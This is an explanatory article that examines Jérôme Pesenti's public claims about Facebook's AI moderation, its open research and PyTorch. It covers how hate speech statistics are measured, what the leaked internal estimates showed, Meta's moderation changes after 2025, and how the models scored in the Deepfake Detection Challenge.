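# Jérôme Pesenti's claims about content moderation and responsible AI at Facebook

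## Pesenti's role at Facebook and the case for open research

Jérôme Pesenti is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who led artificial intelligence at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) from January 2018 to June 2022. During that time, Facebook came to rely on machine learning to moderate users' posts, and Pesenti was one of the people who publicly explained this work. He claimed that AI could find most of the hate speech on the platform, and that bias and unreliable systems deserved more attention than fears about superhuman machines in the distant future. He also thought that publishing research openly would help solve these problems faster.

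Pesenti co-founded Vivisimo, a search company that IBM bought, and then led the development of IBM's Watson platform, as Aiello reported in *Facebook hires scientist who helped build IBM Watson*. He next ran the technology arm of BenevolentAI, a British startup that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Facebook created the post of vice president of AI for him. According to Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research*, Pesenti took over Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the fundamental research laboratory that Yann LeCun had founded in 2013, and Applied Machine Learning, which put AI into products. LeCun became chief AI scientist and kept control of FAIR's research direction. Pesenti reported to Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer.

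By 2020 the organization had three jobs, which Pesenti described to the investor Matt Turck in *Facebook as an AI company*. It worked with product teams on moderation and on ranking posts and ads. It built software such as PyTorch, a toolkit for writing and training neural networks. It also did research, at FAIR and in an applied group. Pesenti's team included most of Facebook's AI researchers but only a minority of its machine learning engineers. Other executives also spoke about these systems, and their statements should not be mistaken for Pesenti's. Schroepfer spoke about technology, LeCun about research, and Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, about how Facebook enforced its content rules.

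In June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it would break up its central AI organization, which had found it hard to work AI deeply into the products. Product groups would take over most of the AI teams, and FAIR would join the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and glasses. Pesenti would leave in the middle of the month. Andrew Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, credited him with the plan.

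### Classifiers and pretraining

Automated moderation depends on classifiers, which are models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. The system acts on items that score above a set threshold, for instance by removing them or sending them to a human reviewer.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful. With the threshold at 0.9, the system flags 80 posts, of which 60 are hateful. The other 20 are harmless posts, or false positives, and the 40 hateful posts the system misses are false negatives. If engineers lower the threshold to 0.6, the system might flag 300 posts, including 85 of the hateful ones. False negatives fall from 40 to 15, but false positives rise from 20 to 215, so about seven in ten flagged posts are harmless. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so Facebook needed a better model to reduce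 both.

Pesenti expected better models to come from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, such as a few words in a sentence. Nobody has to label the data, so the model can learn from enormous amounts of text. Engineers then fine-tune this pretrained model by training it further on a much smaller set of human-labeled examples. Pesenti's example for Turck was XLM-R, a single model that learned a hundred languages before Facebook adapted it to tasks like spotting hate speech or bullying. He later said in *Jerome Pesenti*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview from late 2022, that the method works because it draws on all of the data, whereas trial-and-error learning yields little more than a yes or no per attempt and supervised learning yields one label per example.

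Splitting the training into two stages also lets a company publish the general-purpose base model and keep the fine-tuned classifier, the labels and the thresholds private.

### Four kinds of openness

People use "open" for at least four different things, and a company can offer one without the rest. Open code is software that anyone may read, run and change; PyTorch is Facebook's best-known example. A released model comes with its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so that outsiders can run or fine-tune it without paying for the original training. Shared data lets different groups train and test on the same examples, as entrants did in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Results are reproducible when others can obtain them from the released code, data and description. Reproducibility requires the most work, both from the company and from the people checking, who may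 also need a great deal of computing power.

Pesenti favored all of these, with some care about data. He told Turck that Facebook had first thought of using material from its own platform for research datasets, but then had to ask whether users had agreed to that. It ended up creating many of the datasets from scratch. He also said that Facebook tried to release all of its research models and "often" the base of its production models. By this account, it did not necessarily release the full production systems.

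### The argument of June 2020

Pesenti gave Turck a business case for openness and added a scientific one. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Facebook does not sell AI, so it loses no customers by giving AI away.
2. Facebook has hard problems, moderation and augmented reality among them, that better AI would ease.
3. Outsiders improve the code and models that Facebook releases, and Facebook can use the improvements.
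4. Reproducible research lets people check inflated claims and build on the work that holds up.

The point about losing customers is an inference from Pesenti's statement that Facebook was not a vendor, had no AI offering and had "no plans of having one". That was a fair description of the company in 2020, but a company that sells no AI can still have AI worth keeping secret. In the Weights & Biases interview, Pesenti said that the returns from recommendation and advertising systems had paid for his entire team, a few thousand people, several times over. A rival could have used those systems too. Selling no AI gave Facebook a reason to give away general tools, but much less reason to publish the models that chose its ads.

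Facebook's need for better AI is easier to establish. Schroepfer told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, that the company's moderation crises had given FAIR urgency and a clearer path to useful work. When Facebook began trying in earnest to screen content automatically, after the 2016 US election, no reliable methods existed. Pesenti named four FAIR technologies that had mattered commercially: PyTorch, a system for recognizing objects in images, automatic translation, and RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook used against hate speech and bullying. These are reasons to do the research but not yet reasons to publish it, since Facebook could have built the same things privately. The case for open research therefore depends mostly on the claim that outsiders improve what they receive, and PyTorch is the best evidence for that claim.

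### The PyTorch decision

When Pesenti arrived, Facebook had recently decided to use PyTorch for research and Caffe2, another Facebook framework, for production. Models would be transferred between them using ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. Pesenti told Weights & Biases that he thought this plan was a "hack" and a "non-decision". He told the team to pick one framework that would have support from a community outside the company, but did not order it to choose PyTorch.

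The team agreed that Caffe2 could not be that framework, because outside support for it had dropped. Google's TensorFlow was the only candidate that already had both a community and the features needed for production. PyTorch was popular and growing but not ready for heavy use. The engineers still preferred its design, which allowed more dynamic graphs. With a dynamic graph, the program builds its chain of calculations as it runs, so a researcher can change a model's behavior with ordinary code. The engineers said they could make PyTorch good enough for production, and Facebook bet that they could.

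Over the next four years the company moved almost everything from Caffe2 to PyTorch, and ONNX became optional. By 2020, as Pesenti told Turck, Facebook still supported ONNX because partners such as Microsoft relied on it, but a model could go from research to production in PyTorch alone.

Outside researchers wanted PyTorch to be light and pleasant to use, while Facebook wanted to deploy it at enormous scale. Pesenti told the team that it had to satisfy both. He acknowledged that PyTorch still lacked much of the infrastructure for deploying, monitoring and replacing models, and that Facebook had not solved this problem by the time he left.

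There is good evidence that outsiders improved PyTorch. Amazon contributed TorchServe, a tool for running trained models, and Google worked with Facebook to get PyTorch running on Google's chips. Lukas Biewald interviewed Pesenti for Weights & Biases. Biewald's company makes tools for machine learning developers, and he had seen PyTorch overtake TensorFlow in its usage logs. The account of the decision comes from Pesenti, who had reason to remember it favorably, but Biewald's observation is independent of that account.

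Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch in September 2022, three months after Pesenti left, by moving it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the governing board, while the engineers who maintain the code continued to make the technical decisions. In 2025 the foundation began taking in other projects, including vLLM, a program for running language models. This arrangement is close to what Pesenti described in 2020, when he said Facebook should not be the only company in the community.

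A software framework is an unusually favorable case, though, because thousands of developers use the same code, notice the same faults and can send back repairs. A company gets less back from releasing a model. In July 2026 Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh was using the company's models in assistive robotics. That work benefits other people, but it does not bring Facebook the return on which Pesenti's business case depended.

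### What outsiders could not check

In arguing for open research, Pesenti spoke with the most feeling about reproducibility. He told Turck that too many companies claimed "human level" performance, and that he wanted researchers to state what a system did and how others could get the same result. Facebook worked with conferences on a reproducibility checklist, which lists the details authors must supply about their experiments.

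Outsiders can check a published paper with a public dataset, but they could not check the claims that mattered most to Facebook's users. When the company reported how much hate speech its systems had caught, no outsider could rerun the calculation, because Facebook kept the deployed classifiers, their thresholds and the posts they had scored private. Some of that secrecy is easy to defend. Users had not agreed to have their posts shared, and Pesenti called moderation an arms race, in which people trying to evade a classifier could use a copy for practice. But error rates for each language identify nobody and would help evaders little, so Facebook could have allowed independent checks of those rates without releasing the models.

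In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who had been collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers to study how advertisers targeted people. Edelson accused the company of silencing work that drew attention to problems on its platform. Facebook replied that the project scraped data against its rules and endangered users' privacy, and it pointed to the data it already offered researchers. The dispute was not with Pesenti or about hate speech classifiers, but it shows that Facebook decided what outsiders could examine.

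### What outsiders could not afford

Cost was the other obstacle. As early as July 2019, Pesenti told an audience at a VentureBeat conference that the growing demand for computing power was "keeping me up at night" (VentureBeat, 2019). He cited an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power used for the most advanced systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012. Facebook and Google were already close to the most they could afford for a single experiment. A month earlier, Emma Strubell, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and two colleagues had argued that such costs were shutting academics across the field out of language research.

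Biewald put the same worry to Pesenti in 2022 and asked what universities could do if the most exciting results came from very large training runs. Pesenti agreed that "it is concerning". Just before he left, Meta had switched on a computing cluster that he called staggeringly expensive. But he said the field wasted a lot of computing and could become more efficient, and that open models helped. He mentioned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Meta had released in May 2022. Meta published its code and training log, and gave researchers who applied the full weights for noncommercial use. He was more enthusiastic about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from outside Meta, because he could run it on his own computer, though he had not yet managed to train a version himself.

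Pesenti was right to tell Turck that companies without huge resources could still use AI. He pointed to Hugging Face, which makes trained models easy to obtain. Released weights make a model much cheaper to use and spare small groups the cost of pretraining. But they do not make it cheaper to repeat the training, so for the largest models very few people can reproduce a result in the full sense that Pesenti wanted.

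### Meta's models after Pesenti

When FAIR moved to Reality Labs in 2022, Bosworth promised that its mission of open science would not change, but the laboratory's standing did change. By 2025 it belonged to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that now builds the company's main models. Meta cut about 600 jobs in that division in October 2025, some of them at FAIR, and LeCun left around the end of the year to start a company. In June 2026 Meta appointed Dawn Song vice president of AI research. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported that Song emphasized agents that are "economically valuable".

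The premise that Meta does not sell AI no longer holds. In July 2026 the company began charging developers for Muse Spark 1.1, its first paid model service, at about a quarter of what the leading providers ask, according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way to beat*. Until then Meta had relied largely on open-weight models and free access. In October it went further with its most capable models, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced as a paid service for developers and for subscribers to its coding product. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the standard version as proprietary, at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. (A token is a short piece of text.)

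Meta still releases weights, on varying terms:

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August 2026 | Weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Paid service, proprietary |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October 15, 2026 | Weights under Meta's own license, with some commercial limits |

Pesenti's hopes about the cost of running a strong model have been met fairly well. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) notes that Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip. Muse Spark Open is far larger, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two high-end Apple desktop machines. Many developers may use it for free.

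In 2020, Pesenti could say that Facebook had nothing to lose by giving its models away. Meta now keeps its best models for paying customers, and openness has to make commercial sense alongside the product it sells. Its leaders also defend openness on different grounds. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that when Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in August 2026, he called for lower US barriers so that American developers could compete with Chinese rivals.

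## Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Pesenti hoped that better AI would ease several hard problems, including moderation, and he believed that AI was already doing much of the moderating. In June 2020 he told Turck that Facebook's 30,000 human moderators could not keep up with the billions of items people posted every day, so AI did most of the identifying and flagging, and often acted on the content too. His number is probably too high for moderators alone. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook’s A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, counted 15,000, and Facebook's usual figure of more than 30,000 covered everyone who worked on safety and security.

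Pesenti made stronger claims in December 2022, six months after he left. He told Weights & Biases that "moderation at scale can only be done with AI". He said that AI took the first action more than 95% of the time on problems such as hate speech and bullying, and that the company's statistics showed a threefold fall in hate speech since it introduced AI. But he added that these figures might not match people's experience or hold everywhere in the world. In his view, people's experience of the product mattered more than whether Facebook had enforced its own policies, and that experience depended heavily on language and culture.

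### One model for a hundred languages

Facebook's early tools looked for exact copies of text and images it had already removed as hate speech. Facebook also used classifiers, which scored a post on its wording and the reactions and comments it drew. According to Facebook's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020), human reviewers at first decided what to do with every post these systems flagged. By spring 2019, Facebook trusted the systems to remove posts on their own in a few kinds of cases.

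Classifiers need labeled examples, which are scarce in most languages. XLM-R, the model Pesenti described to Turck, was meant to get around this shortage. Engineers pretrained a single network on about two terabytes of text in 100 languages. Because one network handles all of them, it learns to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. After fine-tuning, it can therefore score posts in many languages, including some with few labeled examples.

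The pretraining method, predicting blanked-out words, comes from BERT, a Google language model. RoBERTa is Facebook's method for doing this pretraining for longer and on far more data. XLM-R combines RoBERTa with XLM, Facebook's earlier method for training across languages. Facebook's researchers suggested that a model could learn from data in Hindi and apply what it learned to Spanish or Bulgarian. This should work best for insults that are similar across languages. The model can transfer little from other languages to a coded word that only one community uses. Schroepfer, in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, also acknowledged that the same words can be harmless in one place and hateful in another.

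XLM-R was also newer to moderation than Pesenti's account suggested. In May 2020, a few weeks before he spoke to Turck, Facebook was still "working toward" using it to help reviewers analyze possible hate speech, and credited its recent gains partly to the older XLM. By November the company had deployed XLM-R in its hate speech classifiers, as Schroepfer wrote in Facebook's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020).

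Two other systems made the classifiers more practical. A standard language model of this type compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the work. Linformer, which Facebook's researchers designed and published, approximates those comparisons with much less computation. The Reinforced Integrity Optimizer chooses training examples from live posts, concentrating on violations that earlier models missed. Engineers then judge the new model by how it performs on the platform.

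### Text and images together

Many hateful posts combine text and an image that are each harmless alone. In an invented example, the caption "time to take out the trash" is harmless above a picture of a bin but hateful above a photograph of people leaving a mosque. A classifier that processes only the caption or only the picture cannot identify which post is hateful.

Facebook used a multimodal model, which converts text, images and video into numbers and combines them in one network before producing a score. Pesenti told Turck that Facebook also wanted to include who had posted the item and how other people interacted with it. The company's version, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, learned from several kinds of violation at once. During training, engineers gave less weight to easy examples so that they would not outweigh the hard ones. They also balanced text against images according to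 how quickly the network began to memorize each. The meaning of a comment also depends on context. Schroepfer gave the example of "This is great news", which can be kind or cruel depending on whether the post above it announces a birth or a death.

In May 2020 Facebook launched the Hateful Memes Challenge to get outside researchers working on this problem. It released a dataset of 10,000 hateful and harmless memes and offered $100,000 in prizes to entrants who agreed to publish their code. Some of the harmless memes were near copies of hateful ones with the picture or the caption swapped, so a model had to analyze the picture and caption together to do well.

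Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook makes strides using A.I. to automatically find hate speech* that Facebook's best baseline model was 63% accurate, against about 85% for people. Half of the test memes were harmless, so guessing would have scored 50%. The winning entry later that year reached about 73%. These scores come from a deliberately difficult test and do not measure how Facebook's live systems performed on ordinary posts. But they show that the hardest part of multimodal moderation was still a research problem when Pesenti was describing it to Turck.

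### Matching posts to known misinformation

Facebook relied on people to identify misinformation and used AI to find copies of it. After an outside fact-checking organization judged an item misleading, a neural network turned the item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items have similar lists. Facebook also computed embeddings for other posts. If a post's embedding was close enough to the flagged item's, the system could give the post the same warning or remove it.

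Image matching works well against people who repost a banned image after cropping it or adding a filter, and Facebook built its SimSearchNet model for that purpose. Schroepfer gave Kahn the example of a false post claiming that surgical masks contained known carcinogens. After fact-checkers reviewed it, the system blocked a second post with slightly different wording and a similar picture of a mask.

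Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts about COVID-19 in April 2020, which it traced to around 7,500 fact-checking articles, or more than 6,000 posts per article. Fortune (2021) reported over 180 million warnings in the United States between March 2020 and Election Day. Nearly all of these warnings repeated a much smaller number of human judgments.

Matching only works on claims that fact-checkers have already examined, so it cannot detect a new falsehood, however absurd. It can also wrongly flag a post that debunks a false claim, because the post may reuse the same picture and much of the same wording. Pesenti described the method accurately. When Turck suggested that Facebook partnered with organizations to find "a version of the truth", Pesenti corrected him and said that the organizations identified content to flag as misleading.

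### Three ways to measure success

Facebook's claims about hate speech depend on which of three measures they use:

- The **proactive rate** is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it.
- The **removal share** is the share of all the violating content on the platform that Facebook removes.
- **Prevalence** is the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating content.

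Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 50 of them, including 47 that AI found before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 47 out of 50, or 94%. The removal share is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the remaining 950 posts receive 5,000 of the platform's 10 million views, prevalence is 0.05%. Facebook could halve those 5,000 views by showing the posts to fewer people, which would cut prevalence to about 0.025% without changing the other two figures.

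The proactive rate can rise while moderation gets worse. If, in an earlier year, AI had found the same 47 posts and reviewers had removed another 53 after users complained, the proactive rate would have been 47% and the removal share 10%. If the company then stopped handling most complaints and removed only three of those 53 posts, the proactive rate would double to 94% and the removal share would fall to 5%.

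In November 2020 Facebook announced that AI had found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed, up from 24% in 2017. Facebook worded this proactive rate correctly, but on the same day Kahn wrote that its systems could automatically flag more than 94% of the hate speech on its sites, which is a much bigger claim because it includes hate speech that Facebook didn't remove. Pesenti's "95% plus" in 2022 seems to be the same statistic, and it too covers only content that Facebook acted on. His figure also fits hate speech much better than bullying, since by Schroepfer's account AI had found only 49% of the bullying and harassment that Facebook acted on at the end of 2020.

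The improvement was still real, because the proactive rate rose as AI found much more hate speech. Facebook acted on about 5.7 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2019 and 26.9 million in the last quarter of 2020. Based on the proactive rates for those quarters, AI found about 4.6 million of these first in 2019 and 26 million in 2020. The number that came from user reports fell only slightly, from about 1.1 million to 0.8 million. These figures don't measure how much hate speech remained.

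### The internal estimates

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published estimates of what remained, drawn from leaked company documents. They describe Facebook's systems and its executives' promises in general, and the published estimates are not a judgment of Pesenti personally. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a partial reprint of the Journal's article, gives these figures:

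| Source of the estimate | Share removed | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook employees | A "low-single-digit percent" | Posts that broke the hate speech rules |
| A senior engineer, mid-2019 | 2%, by automated systems | Views of hate speech that broke the rules |
| Another team, March 2021 | 3% to 5%, by automated systems | Views of hate speech |
| The same team, March 2021 | 0.6%, by automated systems | Content that broke the rules on violence and incitement |

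The first and last estimates are removal shares as defined above. The middle two weight each post by its views, which makes sense because a post does more harm when more people see it. But if the employees counted only views that had already happened, this method would give too little weight to fast removals, because a post that AI deletes within seconds has hardly any views. The estimates also leave out posts that Facebook kept up but showed to fewer people.

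Even with generous allowances for these problems, the figures fall far short of a majority of hate speech. The senior engineer doubted that Facebook would ever have a model that caught a majority of harmful content in sensitive areas, and thought it would be very hard to catch more than 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

The Journal also found that something like the imagined case of ignored complaints had happened. Around 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The company came to depend more on AI, and its public statistics inflated AI's apparent success. Cost may have been one reason for the changes, since human review cost $2 million a week in 2019, according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. Eric Goldman, of Santa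 Clara University, had told Fortune earlier in 2021 that Facebook had an interest in overstating AI's abilities if that would deflect regulation.

### Rosen's reply

Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, answered within hours. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) argued that critics should look at how much hate speech people saw. By that measure, hate speech made up about 5 in every 10,000 views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. The drop was measured from the first such figure Facebook disclosed, 10 to 11 views in 10,000 for the third quarter of 2020, which Culliford reported in *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*.

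Rosen had a good reason for not wanting to maximize removals, because a lower threshold for automatic removal would also remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered. Facebook therefore set a high threshold, and below it could reduce a post's distribution or send it to a reviewer. Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Prevalence is a better measure of what users are exposed to, and it can be low even when Facebook removes only a small share of hate speech, if hate speech is rare and Facebook shows it to few people. But Rosen gave no figures of his own to dispute the internal estimates of removals, which remain the better evidence on whether AI found and removed most hate speech.

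Prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Facebook's own reviewers examine a sample of content views and decide which ones showed content that broke its rules. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of bullying rose on Facebook, and that of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labeled the sample. A drift in reviewers' habits could also lower the figure. Rosen pointed out that Facebook had hired the auditing firm EY to examine its metrics. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its stated method, but an outsider who defined hate speech differently would still get a different number.

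A global average can also hide large differences between countries. Suppose that 95% of views occur in countries where 2 in 10,000 are of hate speech, and the other 5% in countries where 62 in 10,000 are. The global figure would be 5 in 10,000, even though the rate in the second group is 31 times that in the first. Pesenti's concession about language and place applies here. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, objected in 2020 that Facebook's algorithms could show far more hate to users already looking for it. It calculated that even the average rate implied as many as 10 billion hateful views a week. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that people should not use prevalence to draw conclusions about the average user.

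Pesenti's claim of a threefold fall is harder to check than Rosen's statistic. Facebook's published figure for the prevalence of hate speech fell from about 10 views in 10,000 to 3 by late 2021. But Pesenti dated the fall from when Facebook introduced AI, years before it first published a prevalence figure. He also spoke of the "amount of hate speech in the platform", while prevalence measures how often people view it. Facebook can reduce those views by changing what it recommends, even if people post as much hate speech as before.

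### The 300,000 mistakes a day

Human reviewers also make many mistakes. In June 2020 Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, published *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, and news outlets soon reported that Facebook made 300,000 moderation mistakes a day. The figure is Barrett's estimate of mistakes by human reviewers, who examined about 3 million items a day that users or AI had flagged. He multiplied that number by 10% because Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases.

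The result is a rough estimate of human error, and it excludes automatic removals and hateful posts that nobody flagged. It cannot count against Pesenti's claims for AI and, if anything, slightly supports them, because it shows that the alternative to AI was also unreliable. It also matters for Rosen's argument, because Facebook relied on human judgments to train its classifiers and measure prevalence.

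### Moderation since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta gave up part of the system Pesenti had described, replacing its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. American fact-checkers therefore no longer supply the verdicts that matching used to start from. The partnerships continue elsewhere, and in June 2026 the news agency AFP was still checking posts for Meta in 26 languages, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Meta (2026) was still evaluating which of the January 2025 changes to apply in the European Union.

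Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for instance on posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. It stopped searching automatically for most violations and relied largely on user reports instead, keeping proactive enforcement mainly for severe violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million in the next, the lowest since 2018. By the third quarter of 2025 the number was 1.2 million, 79% lower than in the last quarter of 2024. When an Australian royal commission asked Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, for a plausible explanation in July 2026, he replied, "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic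 content*. He agreed that some violating content might stay up because nobody reported it.

Meta maintains that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 describes prevalence as steady in most areas. The exceptions on Facebook were adult nudity, which fell to 0.07–0.08% of views, and graphic violence, which rose to 0.20–0.21%.

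If that is right, it casts doubt on the earlier claims. Facebook had credited AI with much of the fall in hate speech, yet Meta switched off most of the automatic searching and reported no rise. Perhaps the searching had mattered less than the company thought, or reduced distribution accounted for most of the fall. But the figures from before and after January 2025 are not quite comparable, because Meta changed its rules at the same time, and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them.

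The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the changes. According to eNCA, it found that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled. Meta declined to address the findings because it had not seen the study before publication. Both sides could be right, since comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook and could get much worse without moving a global average.

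Meta defends the changes as a way to make fewer mistakes, and it now publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision on Facebook averaged about 91% at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven was wrong. In late 2025 Meta said wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people produced. That could still be more than 100 million mistakes a quarter, because people produce hundreds of billions of items in that time. Precision covers only what Meta removes, and the company still does not publish a removal share.

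Meanwhile, Meta is giving AI a larger role in the enforcement that remains. In March 2026 it announced it would cut back on outside moderation contractors and rely more on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that the company was speeding up the shift and would move more human review to these models by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta deploys a model only after it consistently outperforms existing methods, and people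 still write the policies and handle the most consequential decisions.

One of those decisions is the final ruling on a user's appeal against a disabled account. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, is now preparing guidance for the industry on using language models to moderate content, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

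AI is also starting to help measure the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the next reports would use AI tools to help estimate prevalence. The next report attributed the fall in adult nudity to language models, but some of that fall could come from the new way of measuring. If similar models both remove content and label the sample, they may miss the same posts in both steps, making prevalence look lower than it is. Meta could test for this by having people independently label part of each sample and publishing how often their labels differ from the AI's.

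## Detecting deepfakes and the problem of unseen examples

Pesenti was more cautious about deepfakes than about hate speech. When he spoke to Turck, Facebook was a few weeks from announcing the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to build software to recognize altered videos. He said the contest had brought "tremendous progress" within a few months. He was confident that Facebook could identify some deepfakes and label them when it mattered to users, but he expected an arms race that would never quite end.

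Pesenti thought Facebook would need to combine several methods. The software that makes a deepfake leaves traces in the video, which a detector can learn to find. A matching system, like the one Facebook used on misinformation, might locate the original footage. Knowing who had posted the video and how that account behaved would also help. The contest tested only the search for traces, because the clips came without information about who had posted them or where. He was also relying on the public leaderboard and had not yet seen an analysis of the models' errors.

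### How the challenge worked

Schroepfer told a conference in October 2019 that there was "not a lot of good technology" for identifying deepfakes, as Fortune (2019) reported. Facebook had announced the contest a month earlier with Microsoft, Amazon and several universities, and offered $1 million in prizes.

Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who agreed to let it alter their faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers turned this footage into more than 100,000 clips, though they had time and computing power to include only 960 of the actors. They made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, the method behind most deepfakes in circulation at the time. A shared encoder network compresses pictures of two people's faces into short numerical descriptions of features such as pose and lighting. Each person has a separate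 decoder, which rebuilds that person's face from a description. To swap the faces, the software encodes a frame of person A and runs the result through person B's decoder, which draws B's face with A's pose and lighting. Training one pair took about a day on a graphics processor, so the researchers trained only 6,683 pairs and chose people who looked alike.

The eight manipulation methods were autoencoders at two resolutions, four other face-swapping techniques, a sharpening filter and a voice swap. The contest did not treat voice swaps as deepfakes.

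Contestants trained their models on 119,154 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. By the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models. Facebook tested these on two sets of videos, each half fake:

- The public set had 4,000 clips of actors who did not appear in the training data. It included one face-swapping method that was also missing from the training data. Contestants could see their scores on this set during the contest and adjust their models.
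- The hidden set had 10,000 clips that contestants never saw. Half showed new actors, and the other half were genuine and fake videos from the internet.

Facebook also altered about 79% of the clips in both sets, for instance by blurring them, changing the frame rate or overlaying text. In the hidden set, it also used alterations that contestants had not seen before, such as dog-face and flower-crown filters.

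### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar videos

Facebook ranked the models by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For each clip, a model gives a probability that the clip is fake. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the log loss is the average penalty over all clips. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. A model that answers 0.5 for every clip, which requires no video analysis, has a log loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. About 40% of the submissions did worse than that on the hidden set.

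According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public set was 82.56% accurate. A different model, by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, won the contest with 65.18% accuracy on the hidden set. The rankings changed sharply between the two sets.

| Entry | Rank on public set | Actor clips | Internet clips | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
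| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |
| Always answering 0.5 | – | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The models did well on new actors filmed by Facebook and badly on videos from the internet. On the internet videos, the winner barely beat answering 0.5 for every video, and NTechLab did worse than that. The models still ranked these videos much better than chance, but they were often confident when they were wrong. The best AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video.

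The two published percentages are probably not accuracy in the usual sense, meaning the share of clips a model classified correctly. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls the same figures average precision, which is a different measure. But 65.18% is also exactly what you get by converting the winner's log loss back into a probability (e^−0.42798 = 0.6518). If Facebook calculated it that way, the figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers, and the model's accuracy could well have been higher.

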